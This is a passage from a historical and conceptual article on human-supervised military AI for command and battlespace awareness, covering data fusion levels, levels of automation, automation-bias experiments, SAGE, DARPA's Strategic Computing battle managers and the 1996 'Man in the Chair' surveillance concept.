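# Human-supervised military AI for command and battlespace awareness, from early concepts to 2026

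## Command, data fusion and the human supervisor: the basic terms

Human-supervised military AI for command and battlespace awareness is software that merges surveillance reports into one account of where forces are and what they are doing. Many systems also recommend a response, while people oversee the software and make the decisions. The idea goes back to the first computerised air defences of the 1950s. A 1996 US Air Force study proposed a surveillance system that it compared to an alert person, the "Man in the Chair". The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI command software in 2026, does a similar job. The vocabulary for such systems comes partly from soldiers and partly from engineers and psychologists, whose numbered scales are easy to mix up.

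### Command and the decision cycle

*Command and control* is the process by which a commander learns about the situation, decides what to do and directs forces. Command is the authority to decide and give orders, while control means monitoring and influencing what follows. According to *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), a review of computer aids for ground-based air defence, one commander did nearly all of this in person before the 19th century, with a few aides and messengers. The command and control *system* emerged in the 20th century, and the term covers people and procedures as well as radios and computers.

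*Battlespace awareness* is knowledge of where friendly, hostile and neutral forces are and what they are doing. The *OODA loop* is a common model of how commanders use that knowledge. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and strategist, described it as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Observing means gathering information from sensors or from the results of one's last move. Boyd thought that orienting takes most of the mental effort. In this step, the commander breaks the problem into parts that resemble cases from training or experience, then combines the solutions to those parts into a plan. The decision is quick if one plan stands out, and slower if there are several good plans or only bad ones. The action may be an attack, an order, or just pointing a sensor elsewhere to improve the next observation.

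Boyd's loop is also a theory of how to win. A side that completes the cycle faster than its opponent changes the situation before the opponent has finished responding to the old one, and even a small advantage grows with repetition. This is the standing argument for putting computers into command posts. Roux and van Vuuren apply it to air defence, arguing that better aids shorten the operator's cycle, but they add that the aim is meaningful action as well as rapid action. They also warn against reading the loop as a single series of steps, since a headquarters runs many loops at once, with one team judging bomb damage while another picks the next target. Boyd's stress on orientation also implies that software that speeds up observation but leaves the commander with a wrong idea of what is going on makes the result worse, even though the cycle is faster.

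### Data fusion, from a radar echo to a threat

*Data fusion* means combining reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of the situation. The standard scheme for it dates from the late 1980s, when a group under the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), working for the US Department of Defense, set out to give the new field common terms. The group's first definition covered the position and identity of military objects, and threats. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), some of whom wrote and revised the scheme, now prefer "the process of combining data to estimate entity states", where an entity can be anything. The table gives their definitions of the scheme's levels, with air-defence examples that largely follow Roux and van Vuuren.

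| JDL level | What the process estimates | Example in air defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals and features | A radar turns raw echoes into a track |
| 1 | Single entities: identity, type, position, movement | Software merges the tracks from several radars into one track per aircraft |
| 2 | Situations: how entities relate to one another | Several tracks flying together count as one formation |
| 3 | Impact (at first called threat): likely courses of action and their outcomes | Which aircraft endangers which defended site, and how seriously |
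| 4 | The fusion system itself (at first called process refinement) | How well the radars line up and how accurate the tracking is |

The work gets harder from level 1 to level 3 because of the evidence each level relies on. At level 1, a radar's evidence about an aircraft's position comes from close to the aircraft in space and time, and physics limits where the aircraft can be a second later. Level 2 requires knowledge of how objects relate to each other. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (Steinberg, 2006) gives the example of an anti-aircraft missile battery, which includes a fire-control radar and missile launchers. An analyst who has found the radar can infer the presence of launchers that no sensor has yet detected.

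Level 3 involves judging what other people intend. Steinberg treats a threat as the product of an agent's capability, opportunity and intent. Capability is fairly easy to judge from the type of aircraft and its weapons, but intent is harder. An air-defence operator can look at an aircraft's speed, heading and altitude relative to the defended site, or notice that it has switched on its fire-control radar. But Roux and van Vuuren point out that relevant evidence may be scattered widely in space and time, and that nobody has a good model of individual intentions. Steinberg draws level 3 as two OODA loops facing each other, because what the adversary does next depends partly on what one's own side is about to do.

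Steinberg and colleagues say the levels need not be followed in sequence. The original diagram connected all the levels to a common channel, so that a process at any level could draw on any data, and they note that machine-learning methods may infer a situation directly from measurements. Such a design may leave the person with no intermediate track to check. They also do not insist on the scheme's authority ("We made it up"). One of them, Erik Blasch, had earlier worked with other colleagues to introduce a level 5, "user refinement", which brings in human understanding. Steinberg and colleagues show users outside the fusion processes but say that people can perform any of the functions inside.

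### What the person knows

*Situation awareness* is the human counterpart of fusion. It is a person's perception of what is present, understanding of what it means and expectation of what comes next. This definition comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, who treats the three parts as levels. At level 1, an operator has noticed a track on the display. At level 2, the operator understands that the track is an aircraft descending outside the civil air lanes. At level 3, the operator expects it to pass over the ship in two minutes. The concept grew out of military ergonomics and air accident investigation in the 1970s. Roux and van Vuuren list half a dozen competing definitions, though Endsley's is by far the most popular.

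Endsley's levels closely resemble JDL levels 1 to 3, but they describe a person's understanding, whereas the JDL levels describe estimates that usually sit in a computer. A computer may hold a correct track that the operator has overlooked, and an operator may correctly understand an event that the software has misclassified. Fusion improves situation awareness only if the operator takes in the result. Roux and van Vuuren compare systems that push information to the operator as it arrives, which can overwhelm the operator, with systems that wait for a request, which can leave an important item unseen because nobody thought to ask for it.

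### Supervisory control and the ten levels of automation

*Supervisory control* is an arrangement in which a person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it and intervenes when needed. For instance, the supervisor of an underwater robot arm might order it to take a nut off a bolt, watch, and take over if the nut jams, without steering the joints. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists them in order: planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening to correct it, and learning from the outcome for the next plan. If the planning and instruction are poor, the supervisor has to monitor and intervene more later.

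The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In command, supervisors may equally have too much to do. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan listed ten problems of supervisory control for networked forces, with information overload first. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues review, people supervising missiles while answering messages could handle 16 missiles before their performance fell, close to the limit of 17 aircraft in studies of air traffic control. Under time pressure, they often redirected an adequate missile when a better one was available. Other researchers found lower limits, and one person could manage fewer vehicles when the vehicles needed more manual handling, so no single limit applies across systems.

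Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-level scale of how much a person hands over to a machine. Later writers have borrowed this scale more than any other, although its subject was remote-controlled undersea vehicles and manipulators, not weapons. Soldiers and lawyers more often use a coarser set of terms. A person is *in the loop* if the machine needs that person's approval to act, *on the loop* if the machine acts unless the person stops it, and *out of the loop* if the machine acts and nobody is able to intervene. The table compares the scale with these terms. Its wording condenses the version in Chen and colleagues, and its right-hand column is an interpretation, since the two sets of terms developed separately.

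| Level | What the computer does | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | Depends on whether anyone can still stop the action |
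| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | As for level 7 |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | As for level 7 |
| 10 | Makes every choice, acts, and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

Five different arrangements count as "in the loop". The person compares all the options at level 2, but may do no more than press a button at level 5.

### Four functions, each with its own level

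Another weakness of a single scale is that it ranks how a system chooses and acts but leaves out how it arrived at the facts. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers consider four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

A system can automate most of its analysis and still leave action to a person. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles. Its computers do much of the work of gathering data, analysing it and selecting a response, while a person controls the execution. Saying only that THAAD has a human in the loop therefore leaves out how automated the first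 three functions are. Similarly, a *decision-support system*, software that informs or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person, may do nearly all of the analysis even if it has no power to act.

Experiments suggest that it matters a good deal which function the machine takes over, even when a person makes the final decision. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulated battle in which participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to engage it. One form of automated help listed possible pairings with facts such as the distances between units, and left the judgement to the participant. Three other forms ranked the choices by priority and showed the full list, the top three, or only the best one. The help was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in another.

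When the advice was correct, all the forms improved accuracy, and the single best choice improved it most. Reliable recommendations also made decisions faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with every form of ranking, even the full list, but not with the plain facts. The drop was larger at 80% reliability than at 60%, presumably because people who rarely see an error stop looking for one, a pattern related to what psychologists call automation bias. An earlier air-defence experiment, which compared status information about a target with a recommendation about its identity, had similar results.

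These were simulations, and a trained crew with more time might do better. But the participants made the final selection in every condition, so having a human make the final choice did not by itself protect them from bad advice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can highly automate the gathering and analysis of information if the algorithms are reliable, but should automate the choice of action only moderately where lives are at stake. By that standard, THAAD, with its high automation of choice, depends heavily on the quality of its recommendations.

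The weakness in their advice is that it depends on the analysis being reliable. Operators can at least see that a wrong recommendation is a recommendation, whereas an error in data fusion is presented to them as a fact.

### An invented example: the ship and the two reports

In this invented example, a supervisor is watching an unidentified ship. One ship in ten in these waters is hostile, so the odds that this one is hostile are 1 to 9 before any report comes in. A coastal station then sends a report that is 4 times as likely if the ship is hostile as if it is not. An intelligence summary follows, which is 3 times as likely if the ship is hostile.

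If the reports are independent, Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by both factors:

(1 : 9) × 4 × 3 = 12 : 9

The probability that the ship is hostile is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. Counting ships gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 ships, 100 are hostile and 900 are not. If the first kind of report turns up for 80% of hostile ships and 20% of the others, that leaves 80 hostile ships and 180 others. If the second kind then turns up for 60% of those hostile ships and 20% of those others, 48 hostile ships and 36 others remain, and 48 out of 84 is about 57%.

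If the intelligence summary merely repeats the coastal station's report, only the first report counts. The odds that the ship is hostile stay at 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The screen still shows two reports, but the assessment changes from probably hostile to probably not hostile. If the summary partly repeats the station's report and adds new information, the probability lies between the two results. It exceeds 50% only if the new information alone multiplies the odds by more than 2.25.

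Two reports are "independent" here if, among hostile ships, the arrival of one does not make the other any more or less likely, and the same holds among ships that are not hostile. Software can do the multiplication correctly and still be wrong, because whether this condition holds depends on where the reports came from. Steinberg argues that knowledge about sources is hardest to get in networked operations, where sources may be biased, have their own agendas or be decoys, and that a fusion system has to estimate the reliability of each source from everything else it has received. A person who watches an event directly has a feel for how uncertain it is, but Roux and van Vuuren observe that this feel usually disappears when the information comes second-hand.

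Before giving approval, the supervisor therefore needs *traceability*, the ability to see the evidence behind a machine's conclusion. A supervisor who sees only "57% hostile" on the display can't tell that the machine has counted one source twice. Opening both reports would show that they rely on the same coastal station, and the supervisor could then correct the figure by leaving out one multiplication.

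## From computerised air defence to expert systems, 1950s to 1980s

### SAGE and the commitment of weapons

In the early 1950s, American air defence still depended on voice reports and hand plotting. Ground observers reported the aircraft they saw to filter centres, where staff plotted the sightings and relayed them to the centres that directed the fighters. Tests indicated that these methods could not keep the picture accurate and current in a large attack, according to *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a manual for a later air-defence system. The Air Force turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which led to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of direction centres that each used a very large computer to monitor one sector of airspace.

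*Sage*, a description by Everett, Zraket and Bennington that the centres handed to visitors, explains how the centres divided the work. Search radars sent their returns digitally over telephone lines, straight into the computer. Reports from picket ships, warning aircraft and ground observers came by teletype or voice, and staff put many of them onto punched cards. The computer converted the radar data to a single set of map positions, calculated each aircraft's position and speed, and stored the results alongside weather, flight plans and the state of the weapons. It ran every air-defence routine at least once a minute. When an aircraft left the sector, the computer automatically passed its track to the neighbouring centre.

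More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each centre, most of them at consoles. Each operator had a 19-inch screen showing the tracks and boundaries needed for the job. Operators pressed buttons to send instructions to the computer and could point a light gun at an aircraft on the screen to give it an identification number, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. The computer could force an urgent display onto the screen. Some consoles had a smaller tube that could show why the computer had rejected an instruction.

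People identified each aircraft and decided whether to send a weapon against it. Everett and colleagues class both tasks as tactical judgements. The computer helped operators identify aircraft by supplying the flight plans of expected friendly flights, and helped them decide whether to send a weapon by displaying predicted interception points. Once an operator had committed an interceptor or missile, the computer generated guidance orders and transmitted them to the weapon. Operators therefore made their decisions between two automated stages, using a picture they could not have assembled themselves in time.

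Crews could practise inside the centre, which had training and simulation rooms, as well as tape units that fed simulated inputs to the computer. No Soviet bomber raid ever came, so only exercises tested the arrangement. The Computer History Museum notes that by the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles.

### The Fitts list and its critics

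SAGE's engineers justified giving people some of the work by pointing to what people did better than computers, such as recognising certain patterns. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues had already made a general list of such strengths in the 1951 report *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. The table condenses their list.

| People surpass machines at | Machines surpass people at |
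|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
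| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The list appeals to designers because it seems to turn a hard question into a sorting exercise, in which each task goes to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. One problem is that the entries go out of date. For example, a computer's long-term memory was tiny in 1951 and is now enormous. A division of work based on the list therefore needs revising as machines improve.

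Nehemiah Jordan made a more basic objection in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963). Jordan argued that people and machines are complementary, and that comparing them item by item is a mistake. To compare them, an engineer has to describe the human's task in the terms used for machines, and a machine can eventually take over any task that can be described that way. The method therefore tends to leave people with the tasks that nobody has yet described in those terms.

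Sidney Dekker and David Woods added another objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that giving a task to a machine changes the human's remaining tasks and creates new ones, such as working out what the machine is doing. In SAGE, for example, identifying an aircraft was officially a human task, but the operator was judging a track the computer had produced. If the computer had merged two aircraft into one track, good judgement about that track would not recover the second. Fitts and his colleagues had themselves cautioned against one common use of such lists, which was to assume that people could monitor complex automatic machinery and take over when it failed.

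### Licklider's interim partnership

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later started the US Defense Department's computing research programme, thought that the operators of systems like SAGE were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he observed that people in large computer-centred control systems mainly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. He called such systems "semi-automatic", the term in SAGE's name, and said they had "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal".

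Licklider wanted a closer partnership, and he began his case for it by describing how, in the spring and summer of 1957, he had tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also found that he chose which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

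This evidence is weak, as Licklider admitted. He was his own only subject, and he soon noticed that his main activity had become keeping records. A researcher's work is also a poor model of the work in a command post. But a commander's staff does similar preparatory work when it collects reports, converts them to a common form and plots them, and Licklider proposed to hand this kind of work over to computers.

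In Licklider's scheme, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, draw the graphs and make elementary evaluations of suggested courses of action. People would also handle very improbable situations, which Licklider thought was one of the operator's most important functions because the combined probability of many unlikely events is too large to neglect. He expected that some human and computer contributions would be hard to separate, as when a computer suggested an action that matched the person's own intuition. This would make it harder to establish afterwards who had made a decision.

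All this required a computer that could respond as quickly as a person in conversation. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the methods of 1960. The commander would formulate a problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, long after the battle had ended, the computer would take 47 seconds to calculate an answer and print it on 20 feet of paper.

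Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions in the distant future, and he called symbiosis a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. His case for a human role therefore depended on what machines could do at a given time, and he did not claim that people ought to keep certain decisions however capable machines became.

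### The battle managers of Strategic Computing

Three years after the study group's date, military computers were still far from thinking independently. *Strategic Computing*, a 1983 plan from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gives an example from a recent conflict. Four aircraft used a new tactic against an automatic tracking radar, approaching in a group and then fanning out in four directions. The radar stayed near the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but the forces in the field had no way to program it, and engineers at home took several days to supply new software.

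DARPA's answer was the *expert system*, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as many rules, usually in the form "if this, then that". Because the rules are separate from the rest of the program, people can change them quickly. DARPA also promised that such systems could explain their conclusions, unlike conventional programs, which it called "black boxes" to their users.

DARPA chose three applications to drive the research: a robotic land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for an aircraft-carrier group. It planned for the carrier system to work through a sequence:

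1. Display the battle area, including enemy forces, friendly forces, weather and electronic warfare.
2. Form hypotheses about what the enemy intended, rank them by likelihood and explain the ranking.
3. Generate possible courses of action, and use a fast simulation to project the outcome of each.
4. Compare the outcomes by how well they protected friendly forces, damaged the enemy and respected the rules of engagement.
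5. After the commander had chosen, write and distribute the operation plan, then compare events with the simulation to see whether the plan needed changing.

The commander would choose an option after the fourth step and before the fifth. As in the THAAD missile-defence system, the machine would do most of the work before the person decided, so a mistake about enemy intent at the second step would affect every option and outcome the commander saw. DARPA also intended the system to modify its rules based on the results of each phase of an engagement, so the commander might be working with different rules from one phase to the next.

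### Could anyone trust it in war?

The best-known opponents were Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began as an electronic discussion at a Xerox laboratory in 1981. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme, describe the group's two main worries. One was that the research would lead to "killer robots", when nobody could say how a machine would recognise friendly troops or children in its path. The other was reliability. Severo Ornstein and Terry Winograd, two leading members, argued that computers were too unpredictable to control nuclear weapons, and critics of President Reagan's planned missile defence argued that the software it needed was too large to write without errors.

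DARPA acknowledged in its own plan that defence against nuclear missiles would probably require almost complete reliance on automated systems in very complex and unpredictable conditions, which gave the critics some support. When two senators asked DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, whether a president could realistically be told of an attack in time to decide on a response, he dismissed the question as hypothetical without answering it. Cooper doubted that the missile-defence programme would work, and he helped to move it out of his agency.

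The critics' argument was strongest against machines that would fire with no time for a person to intervene, and applied less directly to the battle managers, which left the choice to a commander. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a report by Pentagon advisers, replied along these lines, describing computers as "decision-aids, not weapons" and saying that officers with operational experience had to take part in developing their use. The Board also stressed that DARPA would produce technology demonstrations, which would need further work to become usable military systems.

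Yet the Board, which supported the programme, raised the more telling doubt about battle management. It warned that no one knew exactly how to do the data fusion needed to plan in a changing battle, and that computer scientists could solve only "primitive toy problems". A laboratory demonstration might use 10,000 items of data and 100 rules, and take a day to respond. The Board estimated that life-or-death use would require 10 million items, 10,000 rules and a response within one second.

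Writing the rules was another obstacle. The Board noted that expert systems had until recently cost about $1,000 per rule. DARPA thought the carrier system would need about 20,000 rules, which would cost $20 million at that price, excluding hardware. Expense may have been a smaller problem than obtaining the knowledge, because each rule required a specialist to spell out a judgement that was often intuitive.

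Robert Everett, who had helped to develop SAGE, was one of the sceptics on the Board's task force. Roland and Shiman report that he thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed extra computing power. Another member, the software engineer Frederick Brooks, feared that the plan favoured glamorous and speculative projects over feasible ones.

### Fusion as a shared task

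Without a way to automate fusion fully, designers had to decide which parts to give to the computer. In *A Framework for Task Cooperation within Systems Containing Intelligent Components*, Schwartz, Kullback and Shrier (1986) used fusion as a test case for dividing work in command systems. They first examined how people fuse information without aids and how existing systems do it. They then looked for where problems occurred or might occur, and proposed that person and computer cooperate at those points.

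Unlike the Fitts approach, this starts from a particular job and its likely failures, not from a general ranking of abilities. Schwartz and colleagues identified judging the relevance of data as a task especially suited to joint work by people and computers. If a radio intercept arrives while an operator is watching an unidentified ship, the operator or the computer has to decide whether the intercept concerns that ship before adding it to the evidence. A computer can search thousands of reports for possible matches, while a person may know that a particular source is unreliable or that two ships have similar names. Licklider had given the computer a "clearly secondary status" in recognising relevance, but by 1986 faster machines and AI had made the division of work less obvious.

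The US Army tried to automate fusion on a larger scale with its All Source Analysis System, which it began developing in the 1980s. Intelligence staff at division and corps headquarters received intercepted signals, images and reports from human sources through separate channels, often faster than they could compare them. The system was meant to correlate this information into a common picture of enemy forces, which analysts would then interpret for the commander. The first standard version did not reach units until the 1990s.

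Data fusion had meanwhile become a recognised field. The Joint Directors of Laboratories' *Technical Proceedings of the 1988 Tri-Service Data Fusion Symposium* (1988) record 468 registered attendees, 303 of them from industry. The speakers included Brigadier General William Harmon, who managed the joint office responsible for the Army system. The symposium took place in May 1988, less than two months before the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down.

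### What reached the fleet

DARPA's carrier project soon split into two naval projects, one for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and one for ships at sea. At Pearl Harbor, developers set up a test room near the operations centre and fed it the same data, but isolated it so that errors could not affect real operations. Naval officers and technicians tried each version there and told the developers what to change, which gave the developers a far better test than a laboratory could.

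The first expert system there, called FRESH, monitored the readiness of ships and helped staff assign them to tasks. Users could question it in ordinary naval English, with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. Roland and Shiman report that by 1987 it was doing in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* repeats the figure and stresses that the system was working on real data. That makes the saving more credible, but the figure measures only speed, not the quality of the assignments.

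The seagoing system, the Combat Action Team, went aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson in early 1986. Exercises that May persuaded the Navy that it was useful, and an improved version went on a six-month deployment, although it could not keep up with events in real time. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University were the people best able to correct its reasoning, but they lacked security clearances and could not see the facts it used. They built the system with made-up data and sent it to a Navy laboratory, which added the real knowledge, then removed the classified material before returning the system for its next upgrade.

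DARPA added a land version, AirLand Battle Management, in the mid-1980s. The programme aimed to cut the time an army corps needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours, using separate expert systems for manoeuvre and artillery. The Army was more interested in this programme than it had been in DARPA's robotic vehicle, and an infantry division in Washington State reviewed a related prototype, ANALYST, enthusiastically.

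Roland and Shiman count battle management as a success, since it gave the Navy two expert systems for planning and analysis. But FRESH dealt mainly with the Navy's own ships, whose condition the Navy could find out by asking. Inferring an enemy's intentions, the most ambitious part of the 1983 plan, is a different problem. DART, another well-regarded product of the programme, also dealt with friendly resources. It was a logistics tool that helped to plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War.

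The programme as a whole spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 without producing the general machine intelligence that DARPA had promised. This was partly because budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 left the battle-management projects without the fast parallel computers they had expected. But Roland and Shiman put more weight on the difficulty of joining the parts together. Researchers could build programs that chained rules or reasoned with uncertainty, but could not combine these abilities in one general-purpose expert system. Frequent changes of management made coordination worse.

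The pilot's assistant had a similar problem. According to the Good Science Project, its separate expert systems each pursued their own objectives and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. The developers responded with software that tried to infer the pilot's goals and select advice to suit them. The pilot no longer had to resolve the conflicts, but the advice now depended on the software's estimate of the pilot's goals.

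## The 1996 "Man in the Chair" study: a machine that observes and people who decide

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme ended in 1993 without a machine that could reliably work out what an enemy intended. In *The Man In The Chair*, six American officers (Carter, Grundman and colleagues, 1996) proposed MITCH ("Man In The CHair"), a surveillance system for the year 2025 that would attempt this worldwide. It would watch the Earth from space, fuse what it found with intelligence from every other source, and deliver its conclusions to anyone from the president to an infantry squad leader.

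The authors, a Navy commander and five majors, were students at Air University, the US Air Force's centre for officer education in Alabama. They wrote the white paper for Air Force 2025, a study that the Air Force's chief of staff had ordered. It carries a disclaimer that it does not reflect official policy. In *2025 Executive Summary*, the university's commander, Kelley (1996), thought the whole study valuable "even if some of the details are wrong". Bernard Schriever, a retired general who advised the study, recommended sending MITCH to the chief of staff as one of the study's top ideas.

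The officers wanted to solve a problem from the 1991 Gulf War. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, told Congress afterwards that he had not always had the information he needed. The information often existed, but several intelligence systems each gave a separate picture of the battlefield, and staff had to merge the pictures by hand. A senior official told the officers' college that one later commander had seven computer systems on his desk. Carter and colleagues wanted a single system that watched continuously and merged the pictures itself.

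### The man who hears the door

Carter and colleagues explain the design with a story. A man is reading a newspaper in his study. His senses keep taking in his surroundings, but he pays no attention to the conversation in the hallway, the smell of cut grass or the sound of the mower. Then a door slams behind him. He may remember that everyone else left the house five minutes ago, that the study door was open, and that a strong wind was blowing through a window in another room. If he has also heard that door slam before, he can conclude that the wind shut it, perhaps without turning round. Without those memories, he has to investigate. He turns, sees the closed door, opens it, notices the wind, calls out, and walks through the house to make sure nobody is there.

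The man in this story stands for the machine. The authors say in a note that they use "man" generically and personify the system to make the concept clear. The people who use MITCH do not appear in the story, and the authors place them outside the system's boundary.

The story captures two features of the design. The system monitors everything but concentrates on changes, and it collects more evidence only when its stored knowledge cannot explain a change. But the comparison is also misleading. The man decides what to do and does it, whereas the authors wanted MITCH to do neither. The story also leaves out deception, whereas a military opponent would try to make a threat look like something harmless.

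### Satellites that send down only changes

MITCH's counterpart to the man's senses is the SenseNet, a network of a hundred or more small satellites. Each would carry one kind of sensor, such as a camera, a radar or a receiver for radio communications. The authors preferred many cheap satellites to a few large ones because a large one could cost $1 billion and would leave a gap in coverage if an enemy destroyed it. Surveillance satellites would watch everywhere at medium resolution, and reconnaissance satellites would look more closely at places that had changed.

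The sample calculation starts with 18 satellites in circular orbits 7,000 to 8,000 kilometres up, three in each of six orbits, which would keep at least two in view of every point on Earth. Each satellite carries only one type of sensor, so each type needs its own 18, and seven types would need 126. "Man in the Chair" stresses that the principle matters more than the exact number. Its closing scenario instead puts the satellites in low orbit, where each one sees less of the ground, so continuous coverage would take more than 18 per type.

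To reduce the volume of data sent to the ground, each satellite would store a picture of the whole Earth as recorded by its type of sensor, compare new observations with it, and send down only the differences. The Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board had estimated that a multispectral image of the Earth, which records several bands of wavelength at once, would take up 1,300 terabits of memory. The board expected laser links to reach 40 gigabits a second before long, but even at that speed the image would take about nine hours to transmit. A less data-heavy map, with a resolution of ten metres, would take one link an hour. By the study's estimate, 18 radar satellites with a link each could therefore map the world about every three and a half minutes. Sending only changes would leave spare capacity for emergencies and for messages straight to troops, such as a warning that the enemy had launched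 a missile.

This saving has a drawback that the paper does not discuss, which is that the satellites could miss gradual changes. The first filter operates in orbit, before any analyst or fusion software on the ground receives the data, and someone has to set how big a difference counts as a change. If each satellite updated its stored picture on every pass, an enemy might be able to move equipment slowly enough that the difference never reached that size. Users could still request images of the area, but they would have no particular reason to.

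"Man in the Chair" cited Clark, a NASA satellite due for launch in June 1996, as evidence that small satellites would be ready in time. Clark was to carry 36 advanced technologies, including automatic recognition of features in its images, at a total cost of $49 million. NASA terminated the mission before launch because of its cost, delays, and doubts about what the satellite could do in orbit (NASA 1998). The cancellation is weak evidence against small satellites in general, but the paper had relied heavily on Clark.

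### Turning reports into a warning

The satellites would send the changes they detected to the IntelSpace, a network of computers on the ground. It would combine them with reports from aircraft, ships, ground sensors and human sources, because much of what matters in war cannot be seen from space.

"Man in the Chair" illustrates the fusion with an enemy bomber. One sensor shows the aircraft on a runway, and another shows that its engines are hot. Together these data provide the information that the bomber is active. If human sources then report that the enemy has prepared all its bombers in the same way, and Navy ships intercept signals showing that the enemy's command network is busy, the IntelSpace might conclude that an attack is imminent and forward this conclusion to the users concerned. Carter and colleagues use the word "knowledge" only for this last step, the interpretation of intent.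 It corresponds to level 3 of the JDL scheme, where evidence is hardest to get.

The IntelSpace would also direct the sensors without a human order, just as the man turns round to look at the door. On finding the one bomber, it might request high-resolution images of all the other runways and choose the satellites itself. A wrong early guess would therefore affect which evidence the system gathered next. If the software mistook the bomber for a transport aircraft, nothing would prompt it to inspect the other runways.

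Users would get information in two ways. They could "pull" it by asking for something specific, as when the commander of a tank brigade requests a display of friendly and opposing forces, without needing to know where the data were stored. The system could also "push" information by alerting people who had not asked for it. In the study's example, an unusually large number of trucks is driving from supply depots towards the front. MITCH would report the movement, suggest what the enemy might be preparing to do, and explain its reasoning on request. Pushing can supply information that nobody thinks to ask for, but it works only as well as the software identifies what is important.

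### Three hundred tanks at a border

The paper uses one example to explain why MITCH would need several kinds of artificial intelligence. Satellites detect 300 tanks moving towards an international border, and the software has to work out what this means.

*Rules* are the simplest method, and the basis of the expert systems of the 1980s. A programmer might write: if 300 tanks cross a border, report an invasion. The computer would then report nothing if a single brigade or a squadron of fighter aircraft crossed, and it would report an invasion if the tanks were crossing for a joint exercise between the two countries. Covering every case could take millions of rules, and the program would not learn from its mistakes. "Man in the Chair" attributes AI's long record of disappointment to these two weaknesses.

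*Fuzzy logic* replaces yes-or-no conditions with degrees. The software would look at how fast the tanks were moving, whether their targeting systems were on and what formation they were in, then estimate how closely the movement resembled an attack. A column of 250 tanks might count as 0.7 hostile, where the rigid rule would have ignored it. Fuzzy logic still does not learn, so analysts would have to keep adjusting it by hand, which the study aimed to avoid.

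*Neural networks* supply the learning. A network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a function to the total:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

When the network responds correctly to an example, training adjusts the weights to strengthen the connections that led to the answer, so that similar inputs are more likely to produce it again. In the tank example, the network has learned from past years that the border is peaceful and that the two armies train together at this time of year. The tanks are also moving slowly. MITCH would report the movement to the appropriate decision makers but add that it looked like normal activity. If the history gave little support to that interpretation, MITCH would warn of a possible attack.

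*Software agents* would handle delivery. An agent is a program that works for one user and learns that user's preferences from the user's actions, explicit instructions, praise or correction, and other agents. The study does not extend its tank example to agents, but a theatre commander's agent might display the whole border, while a pilot's agent might show only the tanks near the planned route.

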